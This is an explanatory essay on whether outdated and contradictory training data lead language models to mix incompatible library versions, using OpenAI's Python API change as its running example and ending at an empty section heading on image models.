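# Do contradictory and outdated training data make language models blend incompatible approaches?

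## The claim and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to write by processing large collections of text. Much of that text describes the same thing at different dates, such as old tutorials and current manuals for one piece of software, or an encyclopedia entry and a later news story that made it outdated. The models sometimes give confident answers that do not work. A common explanation is that they have blended conflicting sources into something no source described. This explanation is easiest to examine in computer code, because a program either runs or stops with an error, and software libraries keep a public record of what each version contained.

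### An answer that fits no version

A library is a package of ready-made code, and its API (application programming interface) is the set of functions and parameters through which other programs use it. OpenAI publishes a Python library for sending a conversation to one of its models and getting a reply. On November 6, 2023, it released version 1, a rewrite that broke existing programs. The first two calls below are the old call for chat and its replacement, as listed in Microsoft's *Migrating to the OpenAI Python API library 1.x*. The third is a hybrid answer, which combines parts of two incompatible versions and fits neither.

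```python
# version 0.28.1
openai.ChatCompletion.create(...)

# version 1.x
client = OpenAI()
client.chat.completions.create(...)

# no version
client = OpenAI()
client.ChatCompletion.create(...)
```

In the old library, a program called the function directly on the `openai` module. In the new one, it creates a client object and calls the function through that object. The hybrid takes the client from the new library and the name `ChatCompletion` from the old. Under version 0.28.1 it fails at once, because the old library has no client to create. Under version 1 it creates the client and then stops with the message that the object "has no attribute 'ChatCompletion'". A programmer who got this message posted the code on OpenAI's developer forum under the title *Error: 'OpenAI' object has no attribute 'ChatCompletion'*. The post illustrates the error but doesn't establish its cause, because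 people also mix versions and the programmer doesn't mention whether a person or a model wrote the code.

The hybrid looks plausible partly because the new library still uses the old name `ChatCompletion`, now for the type of object that the chat call returns, as OpenAI's *Create chat completion* shows. Some mixtures also work. Version 1 accepts `openai.chat.completions.create(...)`, which has an old-style beginning and a new-style ending, because OpenAI kept a shared client for quick experiments, though it advises against using it in finished applications. So one has to check a suspected hybrid against what each version contained, rather than judge it by its look.

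A hybrid can also spread over several lines. Programs for the old library commonly read the reply as `message["content"]`, while programs for the new one read it as `message.content`. If a program makes the new call and then reads the reply in the old way, the two lines never work together, even though each works in some version and every function name is real.

A wrong name of this kind can also arise without mixing. `openai.Embedding.create()` became `client.embeddings.create()`, and most of the other names changed in the same way, but `openai.Image.create()` became `client.images.generate()`. Anyone who applied the usual pattern to images would write `client.images.create()`, which does not exist. That would be a sensible generalisation from correct examples, but the resulting name is identical to one made by blending the old verb with the new client.

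### What a model learns, and from what

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, with no labels that mark statements as true or false. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write an answer, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers follow pretraining with further stages, which *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) divides into training on example instructions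 and training on human preferences.

Next-token prediction doesn't require a text to carry a date or a version number. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models handle successive versions of Python libraries, describes current models as learning from "temporally mixed corpora" with no explicit mechanism for sorting what they learn by time. A model could in principle still learn to tell versions apart implicitly, as it learns other patterns in text. For example, a line such as `from openai import OpenAI` near the top of a file shows which version the rest of the file needs.

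Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model has stored in its weights, as opposed to what it reads in the prompt, the text a user or program supplies with the question. Parametric knowledge has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina's men, who were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model with a cutoff in 2025 will name Argentina as champions. This error comes from missing data rather than contradictory data, because the model's sources all agreed. The claim about blending concerns changes that happened before the cutoff, when the training data include both the old and the new state of affairs. Studies that do not separate these two situations can easily attribute errors to contradictory data when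 the cause is missing data.

A function is deprecated when a library's maintainers no longer recommend it, though it is still present or was only recently removed. Cipollone and colleagues need a rule that a computer can apply, so they treat a function as deprecated once it drops out of the official documentation, even if it still runs. They call an API stable if it appears with identical parameters in every version they cover, and evolving if maintainers added, removed or changed it between versions. An interface is superseded, a milder condition than deprecated, when its maintainers still support it but now prefer a newer one. OpenAI now presents `client.responses.create` as its primary interface and describes the chat call from the example above as the "previous standard (supported indefinitely)", so a model that still writes the chat call produces dated code that runs.

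Hallucination is the usual word for all these errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a theoretical paper, uses it for "plausible falsehoods". For code, Gao and colleagues apply it to output that looks correct but relies on elements that are fabricated, non-existent or unsupported by the context. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) require an explicit conflict between the code and an established fact from the task, the surrounding code or the world, and they exclude errors of syntax and reasoning. Both definitions for code can cover a call to an outdated function as well as a call to one that never existed, so readers can learn very little about blending from a hallucination rate alone.

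### Four kinds of wrong answer

Suppose a user asks for code that sends a chat message with version 1 of OpenAI's library. The table shows four ways the code could be wrong. The example of an invented name comes from Gao and colleagues.

| Kind of answer | Example | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | `openai.ChatCompletion.create(...)` | Right for version 0.28.1; version 1 no longer supports it |
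| Real, but not the one wanted | `client.completions.create(...)` | Exists in version 1, but takes a single piece of text where a chat needs a list of messages |
| Hybrid | `client.ChatCompletion.create(...)` | Joins the new client to the old name |
| Invented | `openai.ChatAPI` | No version has anything of this name |

The outdated answer was familiar in the months after the rewrite. In a forum thread titled *openai.ChatCompletion error using version 1.0.0 of OpenAI Library*, a user reported asking ChatGPT for the correct syntax, trying its suggestion and getting the same error. The library at least raises an error specific to this mistake, with a message that the old call is "no longer supported".

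Whether an answer is outdated depends on which library version the user asked for. Many projects keep their libraries at an older version for years, so the newest call is wrong for them. Gao and colleagues give the example of using `torch.compile()` with versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, earlier than 2.0. Cipollone and colleagues call it an anachronistic error when a function exists in some version of the library but not in the requested one, whether the function is too old or too new.

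The border between hybrid and invented answers is less firm than the table suggests. Like an invented answer, `client.ChatCompletion` has never existed as a whole. It is a hybrid because one can trace each part to a real version, and those versions are incompatible. Tracing gets less convincing as the parts get shorter. "Chat" and "API", for example, both occur throughout OpenAI's documentation, so finding them there would prove nothing about where an answer came from.

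Published studies often count these kinds together. Cipollone and colleagues look up each name a model produces in a version-by-version index and sort it into one of four classes: correct, invalid (real in that version, but not the one wanted), anachronistic, or unknown (absent from every version they observed). They would class `client.ChatCompletion.create` as unknown, along with `openai.ChatAPI`. Their method might not detect a hybrid spread over two lines, since the index lists only individual names. Gao and colleagues group "incompatible or nonexistent" dependencies under one heading. Liu and colleagues come closest to isolating hybrids. Their "Inconsistent Libraries" class covers code that uses different versions of one library in different places, or that mixes two similar libraries, such as the plotting packages Matplotlib and Plotly. They separate this class from errors at a single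 point in the code, which would probably include a hybrid inside a single call.

The claim about blending covers only hybrid and invented answers. An outdated answer is evidence of a different problem, because the model has reproduced one version intact. The same is true of an answer that uses a real function but the wrong one. An invented name supports the claim only if there is evidence that mixing produced it.

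### The claim in four parts

People usually say that the model mixes up old and new material because its training data are a jumble of both. That claim contains four separate assertions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

1. **Training data contain incompatible versions of the same thing.** Anyone with access to the data can check this without running a model.
2. **Models fail to keep the versions apart.** The natural test is to ask for a particular version and see whether the answer changes when it should. A version tag, meaning an explicit statement in the prompt or the training text of which version applies, is the simplest way to ask.
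3. **This failure yields hybrids, and not just old answers.** A model that cannot tell two versions apart might still give the more common one, whole, every time. To test this assertion, researchers have to sort errors more finely than most do, and they have to rule out other sources of the same errors, such as the over-regular `client.images.create()`.
4. **More consistent data would reduce the hybrids.** A direct test would train two models on equal amounts of text, one mixed and one consistent, and compare their errors.

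The third assertion matters most, because without it the "blend" is just a model being out of date. The fourth could be false even if the first three are true, because removing old material also leaves less to learn from, and much of what an old tutorial teaches is still true. The fourth could also appear true for the wrong reason. Data cleaned for consistency are likely to be better written in other ways too, and anyone who ignores this when making a comparison would attribute the whole improvement to consistency.

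### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

Most of the terms used in research on contradictory information in language models come from a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024). *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* classifies conflicts by where the contradictory pieces of information are.

A context-memory conflict is a contradiction between the prompt and the model's weights. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt contains the statement that Matt Garman has been chief executive of Amazon Web Services since June 2024, but the model's stored answer is Andy Jassy. A programmer who pastes the current OpenAI documentation into a prompt creates the same kind of conflict for any model that learned the old call. The model should usually follow the prompt, but Fouilhé and colleagues point out that it should not always do so, because someone may have planted false information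 there.

An inter-context conflict is a contradiction between documents in the prompt. For example, a search tool might return a 2022 tutorial and a current manual that contradicts it. The model then has to choose between them, even if the information in its weights is consistent.

The claim about blending depends on intra-memory conflict, the kind that lies within the model's weights. Xu and colleagues trace it to inconsistencies in the pretraining data and recognise it when a model gives different answers to the same question phrased differently. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as different responses to similar inputs, mainly because of conflicting training data. Different answers don't prove that the training data conflict, however, because Xu and colleagues also list the method of picking tokens and later edits to a model's stored facts as possible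 causes.

This definition also falls short of the claim because it doesn't imply that models produce hybrids, which are inconsistent within a single answer. A model that writes the old call on Monday and the new one on Tuesday has an intra-memory conflict, even though each answer is consistent on its own. Studies of intra-memory conflict therefore bear more directly on the second assertion, that models fail to keep versions apart, than on the third. There are also few such studies. *Where Knowledge Collides* counts only two notable earlier ones on conflicts within the weights, compared with numerous studies of context-memory conflict.

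## How outdated and contradictory material gets into training data

Many developers keep their training data private, so researchers look for old or conflicting material in open datasets and in the public sources that most models draw on, such as web pages, public code and Wikipedia. They have found it in all of these, though the amount depends heavily on what they count.

### Old advice and old code that stay online

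Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers, and its answers stay up for years. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for answers with comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They found 52,177 in an August 2017 copy of the site, but a hand check of 669 showed that a quarter were false alarms. The site had about 23 million answers at the time, so readers had flagged roughly 0.2% of them. The true share of obsolete answers is probably much higher, because the search misses those that nobody noticed were obsolete or that readers described in other words.

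The same study includes a narrower check that doesn't depend on readers. RFCs are numbered documents that define internet protocols, and a public list records which ones have been replaced. Of 21,591 answers that mention an RFC, half (10,793) mention one that is no longer current, and users had updated only 611 of those.

Users often leave an answer unchanged after a reader comments that it is obsolete. Among 669 answers that Zhang and colleagues confirmed as obsolete, users updated 20.5% and posted a new answer in 6.3% of cases. A new answer leaves both versions on one page, and if a dataset keeps the answers but drops the comments, it loses the warning about the old one. Readers left 58.4% of the comments within 24 hours of the answer (a figure that includes false alarms), which suggests that those answers were already obsolete when posted. The date of a text is therefore not a reliable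 sign of which version it describes.

In *API Deprecation*, Zhou and Walker (2016) searched 638,756 Stack Overflow threads about Android and kept the 7,464 in which the accepted answer contained the name of a deprecated function and the thread mentioned the function's class. In a random sample of 200 of these, they found 86 uses of deprecated functions, and the answers or comments acknowledged the deprecation in only three cases. Only about 1% of the threads passed the filter, so such calls were probably uncommon on the site as a whole in 2015. Official documentation also contains outdated code. Google's Android manual still used one function in an example ten releases after Google deprecated it.

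For a model, the overall share of old calls matters less than the ratio of old to new calls for the same task. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) reports 9,022 uses of deprecated functions and 19,103 uses of their replacements in open-source repositories, so about a third of these calls were to deprecated functions. The study uses these repositories as a stand-in for training data because the developers of models such as GPT-3.5 have not released theirs.

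In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) examined The Stack v2, a training set of about 583 million distinct code files. To see whether files had later been changed, they searched for them in World of Code, an archive of the histories of nearly all public projects. They matched files by the fingerprint that Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, computes from the content of each version. In a random sample of 4.6 million files, 17.3% had a newer version, which would mean about 101 million in the whole dataset. In a smaller, cleaned edition, the share was 10.2%. The median update dated from June 2020, well before the dataset's creation in 2024.

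That figure is only loosely related to outdated API calls. A newer version of a file may fix a bug or add a feature without changing any library call. On the other hand, 58% of the files never changed after their creation, and the measurement counts these as up to date even if their library calls are outdated.

### Old copies in new crawls

Much of the web text in training data comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes roughly monthly snapshots of the public web. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on a 2023 snapshot can reflect a much earlier version of the web. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely.

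To measure it, they took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and collected each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then computed each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data gets a low perplexity. For each month, the researchers discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. Because the low point is often broad, they advise reading the cutoff as a range.

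The method gives the correct date for models trained on the Pile, an open training set. The Pile includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, which its builders deliberately counted three times, and three families of models trained on it have their lowest perplexity on text from around that month. The RedPajama models trained on a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their effective cutoff is in mid-2019.

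To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training sets for near-copies of the articles. They counted a document as a match if changing at most 20% of its characters would produce some monthly version of an article, and dated it to the closest version. In RedPajama, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found were versions from before 2023. One reason is that new snapshots contain a lot of old text. A snapshot from 2023, for example, includes versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. Some of these are copies on other websites. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excludes every page from wikipedia.org, but models trained on it still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020.

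The way Common Crawl chooses pages probably helps outdated material get into training data. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) explain that Common Crawl draws each month's list of addresses from its database of earlier crawls and ranks them by their position in the network of links. To model the crawls from 2020 to 2025 statistically, they had to include a permanent core of sites that appears in every crawl, alongside a remainder that changes. They measured whole sites rather than pages, but an old tutorial on a well-linked site could easily enter many crawls.

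The other reason is that deduplication, the removal of repeated text, misses some near-copies. Cheng and colleagues found that pairs of documents differing only in spaces or citation numbers had survived it. Deduplication can also make a model's knowledge older. Removing the two extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia from the Pile gave older copies from the web more weight and moved the effective cutoff to an earlier date. Stricter matching might delete an updated page in which only a few key facts had changed, so *TiC-LM* (2025), a dataset of 114 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, keeps near-copies from different months by default.

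A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 will not necessarily answer every question as of 2019. Perplexity measures how predictable wording is to a model, and a fact that changed in 2021 might occupy only one sentence in an otherwise familiar article. The models in *Dated Data* are old by now, but developers still pool many years of text. According to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), the open dataset FineWeb-Edu draws on crawls from 2013 to 2025, and Nemotron-CC on crawls from 2013 to 2024.

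### Contradictions in good sources

Choosing only reputable sources would not remove the contradictions. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimated how often English Wikipedia contradicts itself. They drew 700 single statements at random from a copy dated November 1, 2024, and used a system built on a language model to search the rest of the encyclopedia for evidence against each one. The system flagged 44 statements, and people confirmed 23 of them as real contradictions. These made up 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. The researchers treat this rate as a minimum because their system can miss contradictions. Across the whole encyclopedia, this rate would amount to between 38 and 122 million statements, given the margin of error.

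In one example, an article gives 1515 as the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of duke of Châtellerault, while a table elsewhere dates the title's creation to 1492, the year of his birth. Most of the contradictions seem to be slips like this rather than old facts next to new ones. In a separate collection of 331 contradictions, 54.7% concerned numbers, and in many of those the two numbers differed by just one. Only 7.9% were classed as conflicts over dates, durations or sequences of events. These shares are a rough guide, because the researchers selected suspicious-looking statements from prominent articles rather than sampling at random.

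The wider web is less consistent than Wikipedia. Liu and Roth cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google bring up conflicting evidence. This is compatible with the 3.3% for Wikipedia, because a search returns several pages and one bad page is enough to create a conflict.

### Wrong, dated and version-specific text

Two texts can contradict each other without either being a mistake. The table that dates the title to 1492 was wrong from the start. An article from 2024 that calls Argentina the reigning football world champions was right when it was written but became outdated in 2026. A tutorial for version 0.28.1 of OpenAI's library is version-specific, and is still right for anyone who runs that version.

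Only wrong statements can be removed from the training data without losing something useful. Without the 2024 article, a model would have less information about who held the title that year, and would lose everything else in the article. Without the tutorial, it would be less able to help people who maintain older programs, and there seem to be many such people. Zhang and colleagues classed 63.8% of the obsolete answers they studied as "legacy", meaning that people could still use them even if a newer method might be better. For this reason, they advise against simply deleting obsolete answers. Cipollone and colleagues collected about 70,000 files in which public Python projects list the libraries they need. In the three libraries they tested, 33 to 71% of the tracked functions and other named elements change across versions. Projects required versions from almost the entire release history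 of these libraries, and many required one that was several years old. Some of those projects may be abandoned, so these figures may overstate how many people still depend on the old versions.

Deprecation isn't always permanent either. Zhou and Walker followed 26 Java libraries through 690 versions and found that 12 later reversed the deprecation of some functions. In three, maintainers removed functions, then restored them as deprecated. A filter that deleted every mention of a deprecated function would have deleted some advice that later became current again. Of the three acknowledged uses of deprecated functions in their Android sample, two were deliberate, to keep the apps running on older phones.

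These kinds of text are hard to tell apart because the date or version is often missing. The system that searched Wikipedia for contradictions sometimes flagged two statements as inconsistent when they described different periods and neither mentioned a date. Adding the missing date or version would resolve such a conflict and keep both statements, provided that the model learned to use the label.

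### Files that mix versions

A training set can also contain individual files that already combine incompatible versions. A model that reproduced such a file would give a hybrid answer without blending anything itself.

People could create these files by leaving a migration half done. For example, Python has two popular testing tools, the older unittest and the newer pytest. *TestMigrationsInPy* (2026), a collection of 923 real changes from unittest to pytest, notes that pytest can also run tests written in the unittest style, so a project can contain both at once. *Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of popular Python projects that decided to move to pytest has risen from 27% to 37%. But these are shares of projects rather than files, and pytest is designed to run both styles, whereas `client.ChatCompletion` never works.

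Language models could also write mixed files, which then enter the training data of later models. In *MigrateLib* (2025), models asked to move programs from one library to another sometimes skipped parts of a file. They also usually chose functions from recent versions of the new library, which may not fit the rest of the project. Model-written text is common by now. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied detection software to 5.1 million web pages from Common Crawl and corrected for its errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate covers web text in general and doesn't measure how often that text mixes versions.

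None of these studies counts the files that mix incompatible versions, and there may be no published count. Without one, nobody can tell how many hybrid answers are copied from such files. A count looks feasible, at least for code. Cipollone and colleagues already have a version-by-version index and software that traces each library call in a public project. These could be used to search a training set for files whose calls don't all exist in any single version. The count would have to leave out programs that support two versions on purpose, by checking which one is installed and choosing the matching call.

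## Why a model trained on two incompatible versions might mix them

Suppose a training set contains many programs written for an old version and many written for a new one, but no file that mixes the two. Training pushes a model to match its data, and a model that matched this data perfectly would never write a hybrid. If models do mix versions that never appear together in their training data, it must be because they fit that data imperfectly.

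### What a perfect learner would do

Take a library with an old version A and an incompatible new version B, and let w be the share of training programs that use A. The probability of drawing a particular program x from the training set is then

p(x) = w × p_A(x) + (1 − w) × p_B(x)

where p_A(x) is the probability of drawing x from the version-A programs alone, and p_B(x) is the same for version B. A hybrid has probability zero in both groups, and therefore in the mixture.

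A language model writes one token at a time, so what matters is its prediction partway through a program. For a perfect learner, this is a weighted average of the predictions that suit each version:

p(next token | text so far) = P(A | text so far) × p_A(next token | text so far) + P(B | text so far) × p_B(next token | text so far)

The weights change as the text grows. By Bayes' rule, the weight of version A is

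P(A | text so far) = w × p_A(text so far) / [ w × p_A(text so far) + (1 − w) × p_B(text so far) ]

Suppose w is 0.7. As long as the text so far is equally common in both versions, the weight of A stays at 0.7. Text that is more common in one version shifts the weight toward that version. If 10% of version A programs and 30% of version B programs begin in a certain way, that opening lowers the weight of A to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.09), or about 44%. Once the program contains a call that exists only in version A, p_B(text so far) is zero, so the weight of B is also zero and everything that follows comes from version A.

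If a user asked this learner for a program without naming a version, it would write old code 70% of the time and new code 30% of the time, and would never write a hybrid. If it always chose the most likely token, it would write old code every time. Either way, the problem for a user who needed the new version would be outdated code, not hybrids. A version tag in the prompt would fix this, because the learner would then assign nearly all the probability to the right version before writing the first call.

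### Whether real models infer the source of a text

The version in this derivation is a latent variable, meaning it shapes the text but may not appear in it. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) splits next-token prediction in the same way, into one factor that infers the latent variable and another that predicts the next token given its value. The idea comes from work on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) assume that each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how it continues. They prove that a perfectly fitted model will infer the right concept if the prompt contains enough examples and the concepts differ enough.

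They also trained networks on artificial text from five such concepts, because real models don't fit their training distribution perfectly. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with their length. Networks trained on a single concept or on random sequences couldn't learn from the examples, so the ability depended on training data from several distinct sources.

In one experiment in *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on an equal mixture of three families of random sequences, without labels for the family. Because they had designed the families, they could compute the ideal prediction and compare the models with it. After four symbols, their four-layer models fell short of the ideal by 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits in two runs. On average, the probability the models gave the actual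 next symbol was less than 0.5% lower than the ideal predictor's. So the architecture can learn to infer a source almost perfectly, at least when the sources follow simple rules and the data are clean.

Evidence from ordinary text is weaker. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that a model trained on both true and false text can tell them apart because truthful authors share features, such as a formal style. The model could then infer from the prompt which kind of author to imitate. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Alpaca, an early chat model, while it processed a question. The classifier predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, where 100% is perfect. This was better than chance, but much too low to rule out mixing.

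Their arithmetic experiment is more informative about versions. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation began with the name of the "agent" that produced it. In one training set, some agents used the true meaning for nearly every operator and others almost never did. A small transformer trained on this set correctly extended an agent's habits to an operator it had never seen that agent use. In another training set, the agents that used every operator were each truthful about some operators and not others. The transformer trained on that set generalised erratically, giving false answers even for the most truthful of the agents whose habits it had to extend.

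Library functions could correspond to the operators, and library versions to the groups of agents. By this analogy, a model can apply its choice of version to a rarely used function only if the training files show that functions of the same version belong together. A file with only one library call provides very little evidence of this.

Joshi and colleagues also found that the network's activations contained both answers just before it wrote one. Simple classifiers could recover the true answer from these activations with 92 to 100% accuracy and the false one with 79 to 96%, compared with less than 50% for an unrelated calculation. This suggests that the network computed both answers and then selected one. If coding models do something similar with two versions of a call, one wrong selection is enough to make the code a hybrid. The experiment was easier than learning from real code in one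 respect, because every equation was labeled with its source, whereas most code has no version label.

### How imperfect learners mix

Coding models tend to follow the version of the code around them, but not always. How often they mix versions depends on how strongly the version of one call determines the version of the next.

With no coupling at all, a model would choose the version of each call independently. Suppose a program contains five version-dependent calls, and the model picks the old form of each with probability 0.7 and the new form with probability 0.3. The program is consistent only if all five choices agree, so the share of hybrids is

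1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.83

Some translation systems work this way, choosing all the words of a sentence at once to save time. In *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) illustrate the problem with "Thank you", which can be translated into German as "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank". A system that chooses each word independently can't allow both translations without also allowing "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön", neither of which is correct German.

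Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, ran what is probably the closest experiment in text to the claim about blending. They trained two systems on the same English sentences, each paired with a German, a Spanish and a French translation, without indicating which language to use. The system that wrote one token at a time mostly kept each translation in a single language, while the one that chose all tokens at once mixed the three. Both learned from the same contradictory data, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

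The system that mixed languages did so less when its training data was more consistent. It kept to one language more often when it was trained on only one translation of each English sentence, in a randomly chosen language. It improved further when it was trained on the output of the token-by-token system, which seems to have chosen a language for each sentence more systematically.

Most language models write one token at a time, so each choice can take the earlier ones into account. Diffusion language models can fill in several tokens at once, which risks combining parts of different answers. In *ParallelBench*, Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) give the example of "New City", a mix of "New York" and "Mexico City". They prove that even an ideal model of this kind must make errors when the tokens it writes together depend on each other, and that this source of error disappears when it writes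 them one by one.

Strong but imperfect coupling is therefore more realistic for an ordinary coding model. Suppose each call after the first keeps the previous call's version with probability 0.98. A program with 20 version-dependent calls has 19 points where the version can change, so the share of hybrids is 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or about 32%. The table gives the share for other cases.

| Rule for choosing the version | Hybrids among programs with 5 calls | Hybrids among programs with 20 calls |
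|---|---|---|
| Each call independent, 70% old | 83% | 99.9% |
| Keep the previous version with probability 0.90 | 34% | 86% |
| Keep it with probability 0.98 | 8% | 32% |
| Keep it with probability 0.999 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Perfect learner | 0% | 0% |

These probabilities are hypothetical. The calculation also assumes that slips are equally likely at every call and that the model uses only the previous call, while a real model can use the whole text. Under these assumptions, to keep hybrids below 1% in programs with 20 calls, the model would have to stay with the same version with a probability of about 0.9995 at each call.

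Ordinary training does little to push a model to that level, because a model can predict text very well on average and still mix versions often. A model that gives the right version a probability of 0.98 instead of 1 adds log₂(1/0.98), or 0.029 bits, to its loss at each call. Over 19 calls this comes to 0.55 bits. If the program is 1,000 tokens long, that is less than 0.0006 bits per token, even though a third of the programs don't work. Feder and Urbanke count gaps of just under 0.01 bits per token as close to ideal, which is right for their purposes, but a gap of that size would allow far more frequent mistakes.

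### Why taking the likeliest token is not a cure

If slips are improbable events, an obvious remedy is greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most likely token. In the example with a probability of 0.98, the model would then never switch versions, because keeping the same version is always the more likely choice.

Greedy decoding can mix versions when the most common version differs from call to call. Suppose most tutorials for one function predate a rewrite of the library, while another function became popular only afterwards. The old form then makes up 70% of the examples for the first function, and the new form makes up 60% of those for the second. If the model samples each function's version independently at these rates, it produces a hybrid 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Greedy decoding always combines the old form of the first function with the new form of the second.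 To a user, this hybrid would look like a confident answer rather than a random slip, and asking again would not help.

Fairly weak coupling is enough to prevent this. Suppose that after an old call, the model gives the new form of the second function a probability of (1 − c) × 0.6, where c runs from 0 for no coupling to 1 for perfect coupling. Greedy decoding stops producing the hybrid once that probability falls below one half, which happens when c is above 1/6. So greedy decoding removes occasional slips unless the coupling is very weak, in which case it produces the hybrid every time.

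Kang and colleagues describe a similar failure in diffusion language models. The task is to replace one randomly chosen item in a list. Each item will most likely stay the same, so a model that fills in the whole list at once, choosing the most likely token at each position, changes nothing and always fails. Sampling each token according to its probability instead succeeds about 37% of the time on long lists.

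Ordinary language models sometimes insert words from the wrong human language, which is a comparable problem. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this happens even when the prompt contains explicit instructions, which are the equivalent of a version tag. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a translation test, stray Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 0.57% of the answers from GPT-5-Chat, 2.27% of those from a large Qwen model, and none of those from Claude Sonnet 4.

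They also examined the points at which a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had a token from another language among its candidates. That token was the most likely one 57% of the time, so greedy decoding would not have prevented those switches. Yet a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. Part of the reason it wasn't ranked higher seems to be that the model's internal vectors for tokens of common languages tend to be longer, which raises their scores whatever the context. It is not known whether the names in a library's most common version get a similar advantage.

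### What could weaken the coupling

Short prompts and short programs contain few cues about which version is meant. Xie and colleagues showed with artificial text that a network infers the right source more easily from longer examples, which contain more cues. The same is likely true of code, but their result doesn't establish how many cues a coding model needs.

A related conjecture is that models mix the versions partly because much of a program looks the same in both. For example, both use the same list of messages when a chat program sends them to OpenAI. When the program later reads the reply, the old version commonly follows the word `message` with a bracket and the new one with a dot. The call that shows which version the program uses may be dozens of lines earlier, with only shared code in between. A perfect learner would still rely on that call, but a model that gave too much weight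 to nearby text would drift back towards the overall proportions of 70 to 30, and its choice of bracket or dot would sometimes not match the call.

If some training files mix versions, even a perfect learner would produce mixed files as often as they occur in the data. An imperfect model might mix versions more often than that, because it could learn from these files that an old call doesn't rule out a new one, but this is a conjecture. Mixed files may also make slips harder to recover from. In clean data, text that contains both versions has probability zero, so after a slip the formula for the weights becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the data include mixed files, the best guess after a slip is that the rest of the program will be mixed too.

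Something loosely similar happens in chats where the user mixes two human languages. *OLA* (2026) reports that models often reply with a mixture of their own, and sometimes start in the right language but switch abruptly partway through. In these chats, though, the mixing is in the prompt rather than the training data.

The limited-capacity explanation has better evidence, though this also comes from artificial data. Feder and Urbanke built sequences in which every symbol stood for a hidden pair of values. The code changed with each sequence, so a model had to work out the structure each time. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had losses 0.143 and 0.134 bits higher than a predictor that knew everything about the source. This was slightly worse than a simple method that ignores the hidden structure, which had a gap of 0.124 bits. Eight-layer transformers reduced the gap to 0.040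 bits, close to the ideal predictor's 0.038. The larger models also trained on more sequences, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training.

Xie and colleagues found hints that greater capacity helps a model infer the source of a text, even when it doesn't improve prediction. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers predicted the artificial text equally well, but the smaller one inferred the source correctly in 81% of cases and the larger one in 85%. The margins of error overlap, so this difference alone is weak evidence. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96%, though it predicted the text slightly less well.

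In theory, examples of correct code may also not be enough, because a useful model has to write programs it has never seen, and the examples don't always determine which of those are valid. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies an idealised learner that is given only valid strings from an unknown language. It proves that, for most collections of candidate languages, a large class of models, including next-token predictors, can't cover the whole language without also producing invalid strings. Adding examples of invalid strings removes this obstacle, and running code is an easy way to get them. The theorem doesn't show that the invalid strings would mix two versions, so it bears only indirectly on blending.

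### Mixing in image models

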